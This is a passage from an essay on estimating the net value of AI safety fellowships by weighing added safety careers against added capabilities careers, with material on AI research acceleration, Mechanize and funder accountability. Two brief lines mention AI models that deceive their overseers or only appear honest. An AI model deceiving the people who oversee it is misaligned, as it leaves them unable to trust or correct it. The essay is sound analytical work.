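Kidd's point about easy problems is an argument from neglectedness. When few people work on something, one more person makes a larger proportional difference. Another commenter in the 2026 discussion illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. Capabilities researchers then outnumber safety researchers by 7 to 1 (10,500 to 1,500) instead of 10 to 1. The ratio improves even though half of the program's alumni went into capabilities, a share the commenter considered very pessimistic.

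To turn this into a weight, let S be the number of safety researchers and C the number of capabilities researchers. A program adds s people to safety and c to capabilities. The balance between the fields stays the same if:

(S + s) / (C + c) = S / C

This simplifies to s/S = c/C. One added capabilities researcher (c = 1) therefore cancels S/C safety researchers, so:

w = S / C

In the commenter's example, w is 0.1. The 500 capabilities careers cancel 50 safety careers, leaving a net gain of 450. The program could have added up to 5,000 capabilities researchers alongside its 500 safety researchers before the ratio got worse.

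All this assumes that the ratio of safety research to capabilities research is what matters. A simple model from an older forum discussion gives a reason to think so. In the model, AI turns out well if the world's total safety research is more than some fraction of its total capabilities research. Nobody knows the fraction, which might be a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth. If each of those orders of magnitude is equally likely, 1% more safety research raises the chance of success by as much as 1% more capabilities research lowers it, so w = S/C.

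Under the model, if 3% of the world's AI research goes into safety, a project that is half safety and half capabilities improves the odds, because its share of safety work is far above average. The capabilities weight in that world is 3/97, or about 0.03.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the AI safety field had 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also puts the 2025 total at over a thousand. Kidd has since put it at 2,000 to 4,000, which may reflect a broader definition as well as growth.

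C depends even more on the definition, since an evaluator could count only the people who build frontier models or everyone who tries to improve any kind of AI. The values of C in this table are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

| Safety researchers (S) | C = 10,000 | C = 30,000 | C = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (technical only, 2025) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 1,100 (all safety work, 2025) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
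| 3,000 (middle of Kidd's range) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The table's range includes all the published guesses, but it also includes weights 30 times smaller than 0.2. The evaluator can narrow the range by making C match the job in question. If C includes people working on image generation, S/C is the weight for an average member of a very large group, which is much too low for someone on a pretraining team. For alumni at frontier companies, C should cover only people who do comparable work, and the left-hand column is probably closer.

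S needs the same care. Someone who counts lobbyists and event organizers in the safety field should also count the people who sell AI products and raise money for frontier companies in the capabilities field.

The weight also changes as the fields grow. The safety field grew from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, which would have almost tripled w if C had stayed constant, because each new safety researcher adds proportionally less to a larger field. But 80,000 Hours says that the AI industry is growing even faster than the safety field in both staff and funding, which lowers w. An evaluator can't reuse the 2023 figure in a 2026 valuation without checking how much both fields have grown.

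### Where the ratio goes wrong

If safety depends on calendar time, a capabilities career can do more harm than the ratio between the two fields implies, because it uses up time that no number of safety researchers can replace. If both fields doubled in size overnight, the ratio would stay the same and the formula would show no important change, but dangerous systems would probably arrive sooner. Adding people can't speed up every kind of safety work to match. Watching how a model behaves over a year of use takes a year, and a legislature may need several years to pass a law.

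A commenter on the forum model similarly objected that 100 capabilities researchers could still kill everyone before 10,000 safety researchers found a plan that prevented it. S/C in that world is 100, so the formula would at least treat each capabilities researcher as extremely harmful. But the model would also rate that world as far safer than ours, and the commenter's point is that it might not be.

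Another commenter argued against using today's ratio, because people's choices matter most in worlds where humanity only just solves the problem, and in those worlds society has probably turned sharply towards safety at some point. If safety ends up as 30% of all the research done before powerful AI arrives, w is 30/70, or 0.43, instead of 0.03. This criticism of the formula seems right to me, though it is hard to say how likely such a turn is.

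The formula also fails if safety research doesn't help much. Suppose companies keep building systems that safety researchers conclude aren't safe to build. Doubling the number of researchers who reach that conclusion might change very little. One safety career is then worth less than the formula assumes, so it takes fewer capabilities careers to cancel it.

The weight can also be set too high. Capabilities researchers need huge amounts of computing power to test their ideas, so 10% more researchers won't produce 10% more progress. A commenter in the 2026 discussion also argued that programs will speed up AI much less in the future than they may have in the past, because so many people and so much money now enter the industry for other reasons.

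### Estimating the acceleration

The evaluator can avoid relying on the ratio by estimating the harm and the benefit separately:

w = (days by which one career brings dangerous AI forward × harm per day) / benefit of one safety career

The number of days depends on how much an extra person speeds up progress. An alignment researcher guessed in an online discussion that 10% more people in capabilities work would speed up progress by about 3%, because people get in each other's way and progress also depends heavily on computing power.

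More recent estimates give a similar answer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments are about equally important to software progress, so 1% more labor speeds up software progress by about 0.5%. AI also becomes more capable because companies train models with more computing power and data. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on how much AI speeds up AI development, attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to better algorithms. Multiplying 0.5% by that share gives a 0.3% to 0.4% speedup in overall progress for every 1% more labor.

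The lower figure is better for headcounts because, as Cotra points out, ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person, so 1% more staff usually means less than 1% more useful labor.

Here is an illustration. Every input except the 0.3 is invented.

1. There are 10,000 people building frontier models, so one more adds 0.01% to the workforce and makes progress 0.003% faster.
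2. The alumnus works for five years before dangerous systems arrive. 0.003% of five years is 79 minutes, or 0.055 days.
3. Delaying those systems by a year would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, so each day is worth about 0.0027 points. The alumnus therefore raises the chance by 0.00015 points.
4. There are 1,000 people in safety work. Adding 10% more of them for the same five years would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 points, which is 0.001 points per person.
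5. Dividing the harm by the benefit gives a w of 0.15.

Seventy-nine minutes is a tiny effect, but so is the effect of a single safety career on the world's chances. Their relative size is what matters, and it depends heavily on the guesses in steps 3 and 4.

| Change to the illustration | w |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.15 |
| A year's delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.1 points | 0.015 |
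| A year's delay lowers it by 5 points | 0.75 |
| 10% more safety staff lower it by only 0.01 points | 1.5 |
| 50,000 people build frontier models | 0.03 |

Someone who believes that time is precious and that current safety research is mostly ineffective would combine the third and fourth rows and get a w of 7.5. That is 750 times the 2026 commenter's figure, though the arithmetic is correct in both cases. Someone with these two beliefs should be very reluctant to fund a program if even a few of its alumni go on to work on capabilities.

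The calculation also shows what the ratio leaves out. It is equivalent to:

w = k × S / C

Here k is the harm done by 10% more capabilities staff, divided by the good done by 10% more safety staff. In the illustration, 10% more capabilities staff would make progress 3% faster for five years. That would make dangerous systems arrive 0.15 years sooner and raise the chance of a catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. Since 10% more safety staff would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points, k is 1.5. Using the simple ratio means assuming that k is 1.

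An evaluator can use this to question a published guess. If S/C is 0.1 for people at frontier companies, a w of 0.01 requires k to be 0.1. Anyone using that weight has to believe that expanding the frontier workforce by 10% does only a tenth as much harm as expanding the safety field by 10% does good. That could be true if computing power almost entirely determines the pace of progress, but it is hard to accept for someone who thinks the race is already much too fast.

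The illustration leaves out differences between companies. An engineer at a company well behind its rivals may not bring dangerous AI forward at all, while one at the leading company may bring it forward by more than the average. The harm per day should also be net of any benefits of getting AI sooner.

### When AI does much of the research

These estimates treat people as the main source of research labor, which is no longer a safe assumption. The most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems that Anthropic gave access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

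*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

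If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have increased research labor by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, reasons that software is only one source of progress, so software progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. Labor is only one of the two inputs to software progress, so it has to increase by roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

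How much one more person adds to a company like that depends on whether AI multiplies what people do or does separate work alongside them. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, its total research labor is ten times what they could do on their own, and, as Cotra assumes, 1% more labor makes software progress 0.5% faster.

| How AI contributes | Labor added by one more person | Increase in the rate of software progress |
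|---|---|---|
| It makes each person ten times as productive | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| It does the work of 9,000 extra people | 0.01% | 0.005% |

In the first case, the new hire speeds up the company by the same percentage as before AI assistance. In the second, the effect is a tenth as large, so w should be too. Cotra's view is closer to the first case. She compares Anthropic's researchers to people living through ten days for every day outside.

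Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that people still matter. According to Decrypt, the company reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. But in the process he described, AI still assists scientists.

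The 88% figure doesn't measure how much human work each change needed. An engineer who spends two days redesigning a change and one who spends a minute correcting an instruction would both count. If most human contributions are brief corrections, the company could manage with far fewer engineers, and one more would add little.

Computing power may also limit how much an extra person can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Accounting for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labor alone increases it by only 46%, and multiplying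 labor by ten multiplies it by only about 3.5.

In practice, the limit could be stricter than that equation implies. If every chip is already busy and the AI systems have a long list of promising experiments waiting, another engineer's ideas only make the list longer, so that engineer's w could be close to zero.

But the same shortage makes some people more valuable, such as those who are good at deciding which experiments get the chips. Suppose 20% of a company's experiments produce something useful, and a research lead with unusually good judgment raises that to 21%. The company then gets 5% more useful results from the same computing power, which in Tadepalli's model makes software progress about 2.2% faster. That is about 40 times the effect of adding one ordinary researcher to a staff of 1,000. An engineer who finds a way to run the same experiments on half the chips could matter even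 more.

There may not be much time left for either effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year. If that is right, an alumnus who joins a pretraining team now has about a year to speed anything up. In the illustration, one year of work brings dangerous systems forward by 16 minutes instead of 79. But each minute lost probably does more harm if safety researchers have only a year left.

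The weight w compares the value of a capabilities career with that of a safety career, and automation changes both. If AI made both kinds of researcher ten times as productive, w might not change. I suspect it helps capabilities researchers more. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. A pretraining team can measure whether its model got better, while a safety team often can't tell whether a model is honest or has just learned to look honest. Safety researchers outside the companies also work without the strongest internal models. If AI makes a capabilities researcher ten times as productive and a safety researcher five times, w doubles, other things being equal.

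The overall effect is probably to make the weights differ more between roles. AI can already do much of what a junior engineer does, so the weight for most alumni in ordinary engineering roles has probably fallen since 2023. It has probably risen for the few who direct large teams of AI agents or decide how to use scarce computing power. A single weight for every capabilities career was always crude, and it becomes less accurate as AI takes over more routine work.

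### Adjusting for seniority and role

The evaluator can start with a base weight for a typical researcher at a frontier company and multiply it by a factor for each alumnus's role. A base of 0.1 is reasonable because it is close to S/C for 1,100 safety researchers and 10,000 frontier researchers, not far from the 0.15 in the illustration, and at the bottom of Kidd's range. The evaluator should also try 0.01 and 1, because nothing here rules them out.

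There is no published set of factors for capabilities roles, as far as I know, so these are only a suggestion.

| Role | Factor | Weight if the base is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher on a narrow product, outside the frontier companies | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Junior engineer on a frontier training team | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Typical researcher on a frontier training team | 1 | 0.1 |
| Senior researcher who chooses experiments and directs AI agents | 5 | 0.5 |
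| Research lead whose decisions shape a whole generation of models | 30 | 3 |

The top factors are large because talent in this field is very uneven. 80,000 Hours writes that the best performers are considerably more productive than their peers, and that AI companies can pay employees millions of dollars to speed up progress. A company that pays one researcher ten times as much as another presumably expects to gain at least ten times as much from them. But pay is an imperfect guide to harm, because some of the company's gain comes at its rivals' expense and doesn't speed up AI progress overall.

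These factors vary so much that one person can account for most of the total. Suppose a program adds ten capabilities careers, for eight junior engineers, one senior researcher and one research lead. Multiplying the headcount by the base weight gives a harm equal to 1 safety career. Adding up the individual weights gives 3.9, of which the research lead accounts for 3. An evaluator with limited time should therefore investigate the one or two most senior alumni carefully before deciding whether to weight the junior engineers at 0.05 or 0.1.

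Safety careers also need to be weighted by individual impact. Someone who founds a new area of safety research may be worth dozens of typical safety researchers, so a valuation that multiplies capabilities leads by 30 but counts every safety researcher as 1 will make programs look worse than they are. If alumni on both sides are five times as productive as the typical person in their field, the two factors cancel and the base weight still applies.

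They won't cancel if the strongest alumni are more likely to choose one side. Frontier companies can outbid safety organizations for the people they most want, so the alumni who go into capabilities could be more able on average than those who stay in safety. A program that keeps its mentors' ratings of each fellow could check this by comparing the two groups' ratings.

Roles also change over time. Suppose an alumnus spends two years as a junior engineer, two as a typical researcher and one as a research lead. Their average weight over the five years, using the table, is 0.66, about 13 times their starting weight.

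## Alumni who found AI companies

An alumnus who founds an AI company can create jobs that nobody would otherwise have held, attract investors and decide what hundreds of people work on, whereas a research lead (suggested weight 3) joins a company that already exists. An alumnus who founds a safety organization can do the same for safety work. Founders of either kind are rare, but one can outweigh all the program's other alumni.

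### One founder and 99 ordinary careers

Suppose a program adds 99 ordinary careers, 88 in safety and 11 in capabilities. If each capabilities career cancels out 0.1 of a safety career, the 99 together are worth 86.9 safety careers. The program's total then depends on what the hundredth person does. The values assigned to founders here are invented.

| The hundredth alumnus | Value in safety careers | Program total |
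|---|---|---|
| Does ordinary safety research | 1 | 87.9 |
| Founds a safety organization | 100 | 186.9 |
| Founds a capabilities company | −100 | −13.1 |

In the last row, the 12 capabilities careers have an average weight of about 8.4, but eleven have a weight of 0.1 and the founder has a weight of 100. If next year's program adds 11 ordinary capabilities careers and no founder, an evaluator who uses the average will estimate that they cancel out the benefit of 93 safety careers instead of 1.1. Dropping the founder as an outlier is no better, since the first program did harm only because of the founder.

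A single program's record is also weak evidence about the risk. If each alumnus has a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding such a company, a program with 100 alumni has a 90% chance of producing no founder, and its record will then show a value of about 88 safety careers. Its expected value is only about 78, because it produces a tenth of a founder on average, which offsets 10 safety careers. The programs that happen to produce a founder will look terrible even if they chose and taught people in the same way as the others.

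The evaluator should list founders of AI companies on a separate line and estimate how often programs produce them by pooling data from many programs. The evaluator should do the same for founders of safety organizations, because a program that happens to have produced one will look better than its future results are likely to be.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI measures how fast AI is improving and forecasts its effects. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, and its funders included Coefficient Giving. In April 2025 he announced a company, Mechanize, with two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025) that Barnett had already left Epoch and that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month.

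The new company's goal was "the full automation of the economy". In its announcement, the company estimated the potential market at $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world's workers earn. It started with software development. Its training environments imitate workplaces, with email, chat, code editors and browsers, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

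Many people who worried about AI risk were angry. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, collected other reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. One came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who found it jarring that people who had built evaluations as a public good were now using that work to speed AI up.

Another critic was more worried about trust. A forecasting group is less likely to be biased if it hires people who disagree about AI risk, and outsiders will talk to it more freely if they don't expect its staff to profit from what they learn. A departure like this one gives funders a reason to support only groups whose staff share their views, which would make the forecasts worse.

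Barnett replied that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down. Mechanize had its own investors, and he said it didn't plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that supported him at Epoch had no condition about slowing AI. He also thought it absurd that a past grant should bind an employee to the funder's views indefinitely. One critic answered that the obligation could be temporary, like the limits on what some government officials can do after leaving office.

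Besiroglu disputed that the founders had ever been part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, largely agreed. He wrote that the founders had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to speeding up AI, so he didn't feel betrayed.

Epoch's position was less clear than either side's. In January 2025 its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that he took AI risks seriously and thought they were worth preparing for. After the Mechanize announcement, he wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development, so that people could benefit sooner. He worried less about a violent AI takeover than about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence. He wouldn't accept a 100-year delay in AI development even if it cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then.

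Sevilla said that these were his personal views, that Epoch's staff held a range of opinions, and that he had become more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more. This makes the founders' move less of a reversal than "traitor" implies. It is also a problem for donors, because in February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025 and may have spent some of it after its director changed his mind about the risks that prompted the donations.

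Mechanize grew quickly. By February 2026 it was selling training environments to "the leading AI labs", according to its job advertisement *Software Engineering Intern* (2026). In April it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. In May it released a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a working imitation of a Game Boy Advance console from scratch, according to iFeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

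In August, Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) that Google was in talks to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology, in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. The recruits would help evaluate and develop Google's models. Google has since completed the deal, and Besiroglu has been at Google DeepMind since August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report.

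Mechanize succeeded, at least commercially, although one skeptic of the outcry over its launch had pointed out that startups with enormous ambitions usually fail. But the size of the deal reflects what the team is worth to Google, which wanted to catch up with its rivals in coding. An evaluator can't infer from it how much sooner powerful AI will arrive.

### What to enter for grants to Epoch

Mechanize's three founders were staff at Epoch rather than trainees, so their time there doesn't put them in any training program's alumni count. An evaluator of fellowships shouldn't add Mechanize to the fellowships' record just because the same funder supported Epoch. But a valuation of the grants to Epoch should include the company as a side effect, because the grants helped pay the founders to study AI progress for years, and that work gave them a reputation and contacts in the industry.

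The main entry should still be Epoch's research. Sevilla has said that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with both. Such research can help governments prepare, but it can also help companies. Ngo warned in December 2024 that publishing tests of how well AI can do AI research is very similar to what someone would do to speed that research up. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, so at least one frontier company found Epoch's tests useful.

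For Mechanize itself, the evaluator can start with a headcount. Suppose the three founders count as research leads, with a weight of 3 each, and the other 32 people as typical frontier researchers, with a weight of 0.1 each. The company then does as much harm as 12.2 safety careers do good. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the three would have founded something similar without Epoch, and that competitors would have supplied half of the same training environments anyway. The harm due to the grants is:

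12.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3 safety careers

A headcount could miss most of the effect, because Mechanize's products can improve several companies' models at once. We can instead estimate the effect from acceleration, using the illustration behind the estimate of w, in which each day of acceleration cancels about 2.7 safety careers. If Mechanize's products brought dangerous AI forward by a month, that would cancel about 83 safety careers, and the grants would be responsible for about 21 of them after the same two adjustments. Someone who thinks faster AI is good would count these figures as benefits.

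Those estimates describe how the grants turned out. They don't show that the funder made a bad decision, because in 2023 nobody knew that these employees would start this company. If the chance seemed to be 5% at the time, the expected loss was about 1 safety career, even on the higher estimate. A funder considering a similar group today should assume a higher chance, and could ask the group's leaders what they think about faster AI progress before funding several years of work.

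### The frontier companies' links to AI safety

Some people extend the charge against Mechanize's founders to the wider AI safety community. They argue that it helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the resulting acceleration outweighs most of the good the community has done since. The history supports part of this argument, more strongly for some of the companies than for others.

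DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the 2010 Singularity Summit. The summit was run by an institute co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, so the AI safety community seems to have given DeepMind money and contacts more than the idea of building general AI. The founders might also have found another investor without the summit.

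OpenAI began in 2015, partly because Elon Musk and Sam Altman feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would control advanced AI. Altman wrote in a 2023 social media post that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. The post was short and teased Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, so it is weak evidence of how much he mattered. Coefficient Giving granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, after it was founded.

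Anthropic has the closest link to the safety community. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 with safety as a stated aim. Jaan Tallinn, a longtime funder of work on AI risk, led its first investment round. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the biggest donors to the same causes, led the second. Without the safety community, Anthropic would probably be a very different company, if it existed at all.

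This history was one reason Lightcone, Habryka's organization, closed its Berkeley offices in March 2023. The offices had opened in August 2021 as a workspace for people working on AI risk and related causes, and cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Habryka had assumed the community around the offices was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had already been losing confidence in that, and lost much more when Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in late 2022.

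Habryka thought the community had played a substantial part in founding all three AI companies and had brought advanced AI closer. He thought Anthropic's plan relied on trusting the company's leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. He considered growing the community likely enough to do harm that he couldn't justify spending money and effort on it.

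His colleague Ben Pace gave practical reasons as well. Running two sites divided the team's attention, and an office is hard to experiment with once people depend on it. Pace also objected to where the community's resources ended up. He listed FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic among the projects that had gained from the community without being built on values he cared about, such as integrity. He also thought more of the newcomers were looking for an interesting, well-paid job.

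Estimates of the acceleration varied widely. One person in the discussion expected it to be around five years. Habryka gave only about a 3% chance that it was more than a decade, because by then computing would have become cheap enough for somebody to try the same methods.

A commenter asked how this related to the offices. The offices hadn't founded an AI company, and the commenter's impression was that people there strongly disapproved of bringing advanced AI closer. A community can do harm overall while some of its projects do good. Pace said an office could contribute to a disaster like FTX if, for example, a clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics gained a good reputation there, then recruited talented people who thought they would be doing good.

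That could happen at a fellowship too, but the evaluator would need to know how often it does. Lightcone still went on to open Lighthaven, an events venue. A Lightcone staff member explained that the team had come to regret the community it had invested in but still thought in-person spaces were important.

The commenter's objection seems right for most present programs. MATS ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22, after all three companies had been founded, so it can't have caused any of them. An evaluator can still use the foundings to estimate how often people drawn in by concern about AI risk go on to start influential AI companies. That rate has probably fallen for companies that train frontier models, since a new one now needs billions of dollars. But a small team with much less money can still matter by selling to those companies, as Mechanize does.

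### Drawing the same boundary for credit and blame

The argument about the three companies came up again in the 2026 discussion of field-building. One commenter wrote that the companies were, loosely speaking, a result of field-building by people worried about extinction. The commenter thought that field-building had probably been strongly net negative so far if the companies are counted, but wasn't sure they should be.

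Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The community has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and people worldwide draw on its ideas when deciding what to do. He thought this could outweigh the harm from the acceleration, but still found it plausible that the net effect was strongly negative.

Asya Bergal, who works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, made a similar argument but was more optimistic. She doubts that slower progress would have given the world much more useful time, because without the safety movement, people would have understood the same risks less well. She also expects field-building to speed up AI much less in future. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, which gives her a stake in the answer but is no reason to reject her argument.

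The acceleration illustration shows how far apart these views are. At its rates, bringing dangerous AI forward by a year cancels the benefit of about 1,000 safety careers, so two months would cancel about 170 and five years would cancel 5,000. If the movement gets credit only for the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 safety field, it breaks even at about 13 months of acceleration. The true break-even point could be several years, because the first few hundred researchers were probably worth more than the average assumed here, and Habryka would add the value of public awareness.

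Habryka and Bergal disagree about the total, but both accept that evaluators must apply the same boundary to credit and blame. An evaluator can choose any row of this table as long as they take both columns from that row.

| Boundary | Blame includes | Credit includes |
|---|---|---|
| One program's alumni | Capabilities companies they founded | Safety organizations they founded |
| Everything one funder supported | Mechanize, through grants to Epoch | Epoch's research and the funder's other grants |
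| The whole safety movement | Its part in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Its part in the safety field, public awareness and regulation |

Mixing rows can produce almost any answer. A critic can make a fellowship look very harmful by blaming it for the founding of OpenAI but crediting it only with its own alumni. The same fellowship will look very beneficial if a supporter credits it with the whole movement's influence on governments and blames it only for a few pretraining engineers.

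A wide boundary can also hide differences that matter to a funder. Habryka thinks some field-building is predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad. His rough test is where a program sends people. He is suspicious of programs that mainly lead to places where the incentives favor building stronger AI or gaining personal power, and prefers programs that put people in positions to help others understand what is happening. A funder can apply this test to next year's program without first deciding who was responsible for the founding of OpenAI.

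The valuation includes safety founders such as Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them. He received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, in his first week at university. According to the Multiplier essay, he later studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, began safety research on a grant in 2022 and attended MATS in early 2023. He started Apollo because he thought the biggest problem was models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for this.

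Hobbhahn was already doing safety research, so MATS would get no credit for him under the table of paths with and without the program. That is too low if MATS helped lead him to found Apollo. Suppose Apollo's work is worth 20 safety careers, after subtracting what its staff would have done elsewhere, and there is a 40% chance he wouldn't have founded it without MATS. MATS then gets credit for 40% of 20, or 8 safety careers.

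If another alumnus founds a capabilities company that does 20 safety careers' worth of harm, and there is again a 40% chance that the alumnus would not have founded it without MATS, the harm attributed to MATS is also 8 careers' worth. If the evaluator credits MATS with the researchers Apollo later trains, the harm has to include the effects of the engineers the capabilities company trains and of any rivals that speed up in response.

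## Computing the net value, with a worked example

Three invented programs, P, Q and R, each cost $2 million and train 100 people. A few years later, each has 70 alumni in safety work, 10 in capabilities work and 20 doing something else. None of the alumni has founded an AI company, so founders don't need a separate line. The three programs would look identical in a funding application.

They differ in what their alumni would have done otherwise. For now, assume that good comparison groups have settled this.

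| Program | Without it: safety / capabilities / other | Added safety careers | Added capabilities careers | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 / 8 / 42 | 20 | 2 | 20 − 2w |
| Q | 50 / 2 / 48 | 20 | 8 | 20 − 8w |
| R | 50 / 15 / 35 | 20 | −5 | 20 + 5w |

Q brought a net 28 people into AI, 8 of them into capabilities work. Q and R each have 10 alumni working on capabilities, but without R, 15 of R's alumni would have done so.

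An evaluator who skips the comparison and subtracts the raw totals gets 70 − 10w for all three programs.

| w | P | Q | R | Raw totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.98 | 19.92 | 20.05 | 69.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.8 | 19.2 | 20.5 | 69 |
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 25 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | −20 | 45 | 20 |

At published weights, which go no higher than 0.2, the three programs are worth nearly the same, though the raw method still overstates them more than threefold. At a weight of 5, R is worth 45 safety careers and Q is worth −20, but the raw method values both at 20.

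### Break-even weights

P breaks even at a weight of 10, where 20 − 2w is zero. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, calls this kind of figure a switching value and requires officials to calculate one for at least their preferred option. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes an invented project with an initial cost of £2 million, which could rise to about £2.58 million before the project's net value reached zero.

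A net value above zero isn't enough to justify a $2 million grant, because the money could do good elsewhere. Suppose the funder's next-best grant costs the same and is certain to be worth 15 safety careers. The evaluator can then solve for the weight at which each program's net value is 15 instead of zero.

| | Break-even weight against no grant | Break-even weight against the next-best grant |
|---|---|---|
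| P | 10 | 2.5 |
| Q | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| R | None at positive w | None at positive w |
| Raw totals | 7 | 5.5 |

The raw method's figure of 7 is too low for P and far too high for Q. A funder who relied on it and thought w might be as high as 5 would conclude that all three programs were safe to fund.

A break-even weight is useful only if someone judges how likely the true weight is to exceed it. P's break-even weight of 10 is higher than the 7.5 that comes from assuming both that time is precious and that safety research achieves little. Q's break-even weight of 2.5 is far above the published guesses, but someone with fairly pessimistic views could believe the true weight is that high. The true weight must be below 0.625 for Q to beat the next-best grant, which is much harder to be confident about.

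R would break even only at a weight of −4, where one capabilities career does as much good as four safety careers. Evaluators also shouldn't rank programs by added safety careers per added capabilities career. That ratio is 10 for P, 2.5 for Q and −4 for R, so it ranks R last even though R reduces capabilities work. HM Treasury warns about a similar problem with benefit-cost ratios when an impact is positive in some options and negative in others. Unlike the net value, the ratio depends on whether the analyst treats the impact as a benefit or a cost.

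Switching values can also show when one program overtakes another. P, Q and R all add 20 safety careers, so their ranking depends only on the sign of w. At any positive weight, R is best and Q is worst, and at any negative weight the order reverses. A better version of Q might have the same alumni today, only 40 of whom would have done safety work without the program. Its net value would be 30 − 8w, which is higher than R's up to a weight of about 0.8 and higher than P's up to about 1.7. A funder choosing between this version of Q and the other two programs needs to know roughly how large w is, as well as its sign.

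### When the sign of w is uncertain

Suppose the funder considers three scenarios: a 25% chance that faster AI does good and w is −0.5, a 50% chance that w is 0.1, and a 25% chance that w is 5. A safety career does the same amount of good in each.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = −0.5 (25%) | 21 | 24 | 17.5 |
| w = 0.1 (50%) | 19.8 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| w = 5 (25%) | 10 | −20 | 45 |
| **Expected net value** | **17.65** | **10.6** | **25.9** |
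| **Expected net value per $1M** | **8.8** | **5.3** | **12.9** |

The expected value multiplies each result by its probability and adds up the products. Since each net value is a straight-line function of w, the evaluator can also put the average weight into the formula:

0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.175

For Q, the net value is 20 − 8 × 1.175 = 10.6. The last row divides the net value by the cost in millions of dollars, as the Center for AI Safety did with its QARYs.

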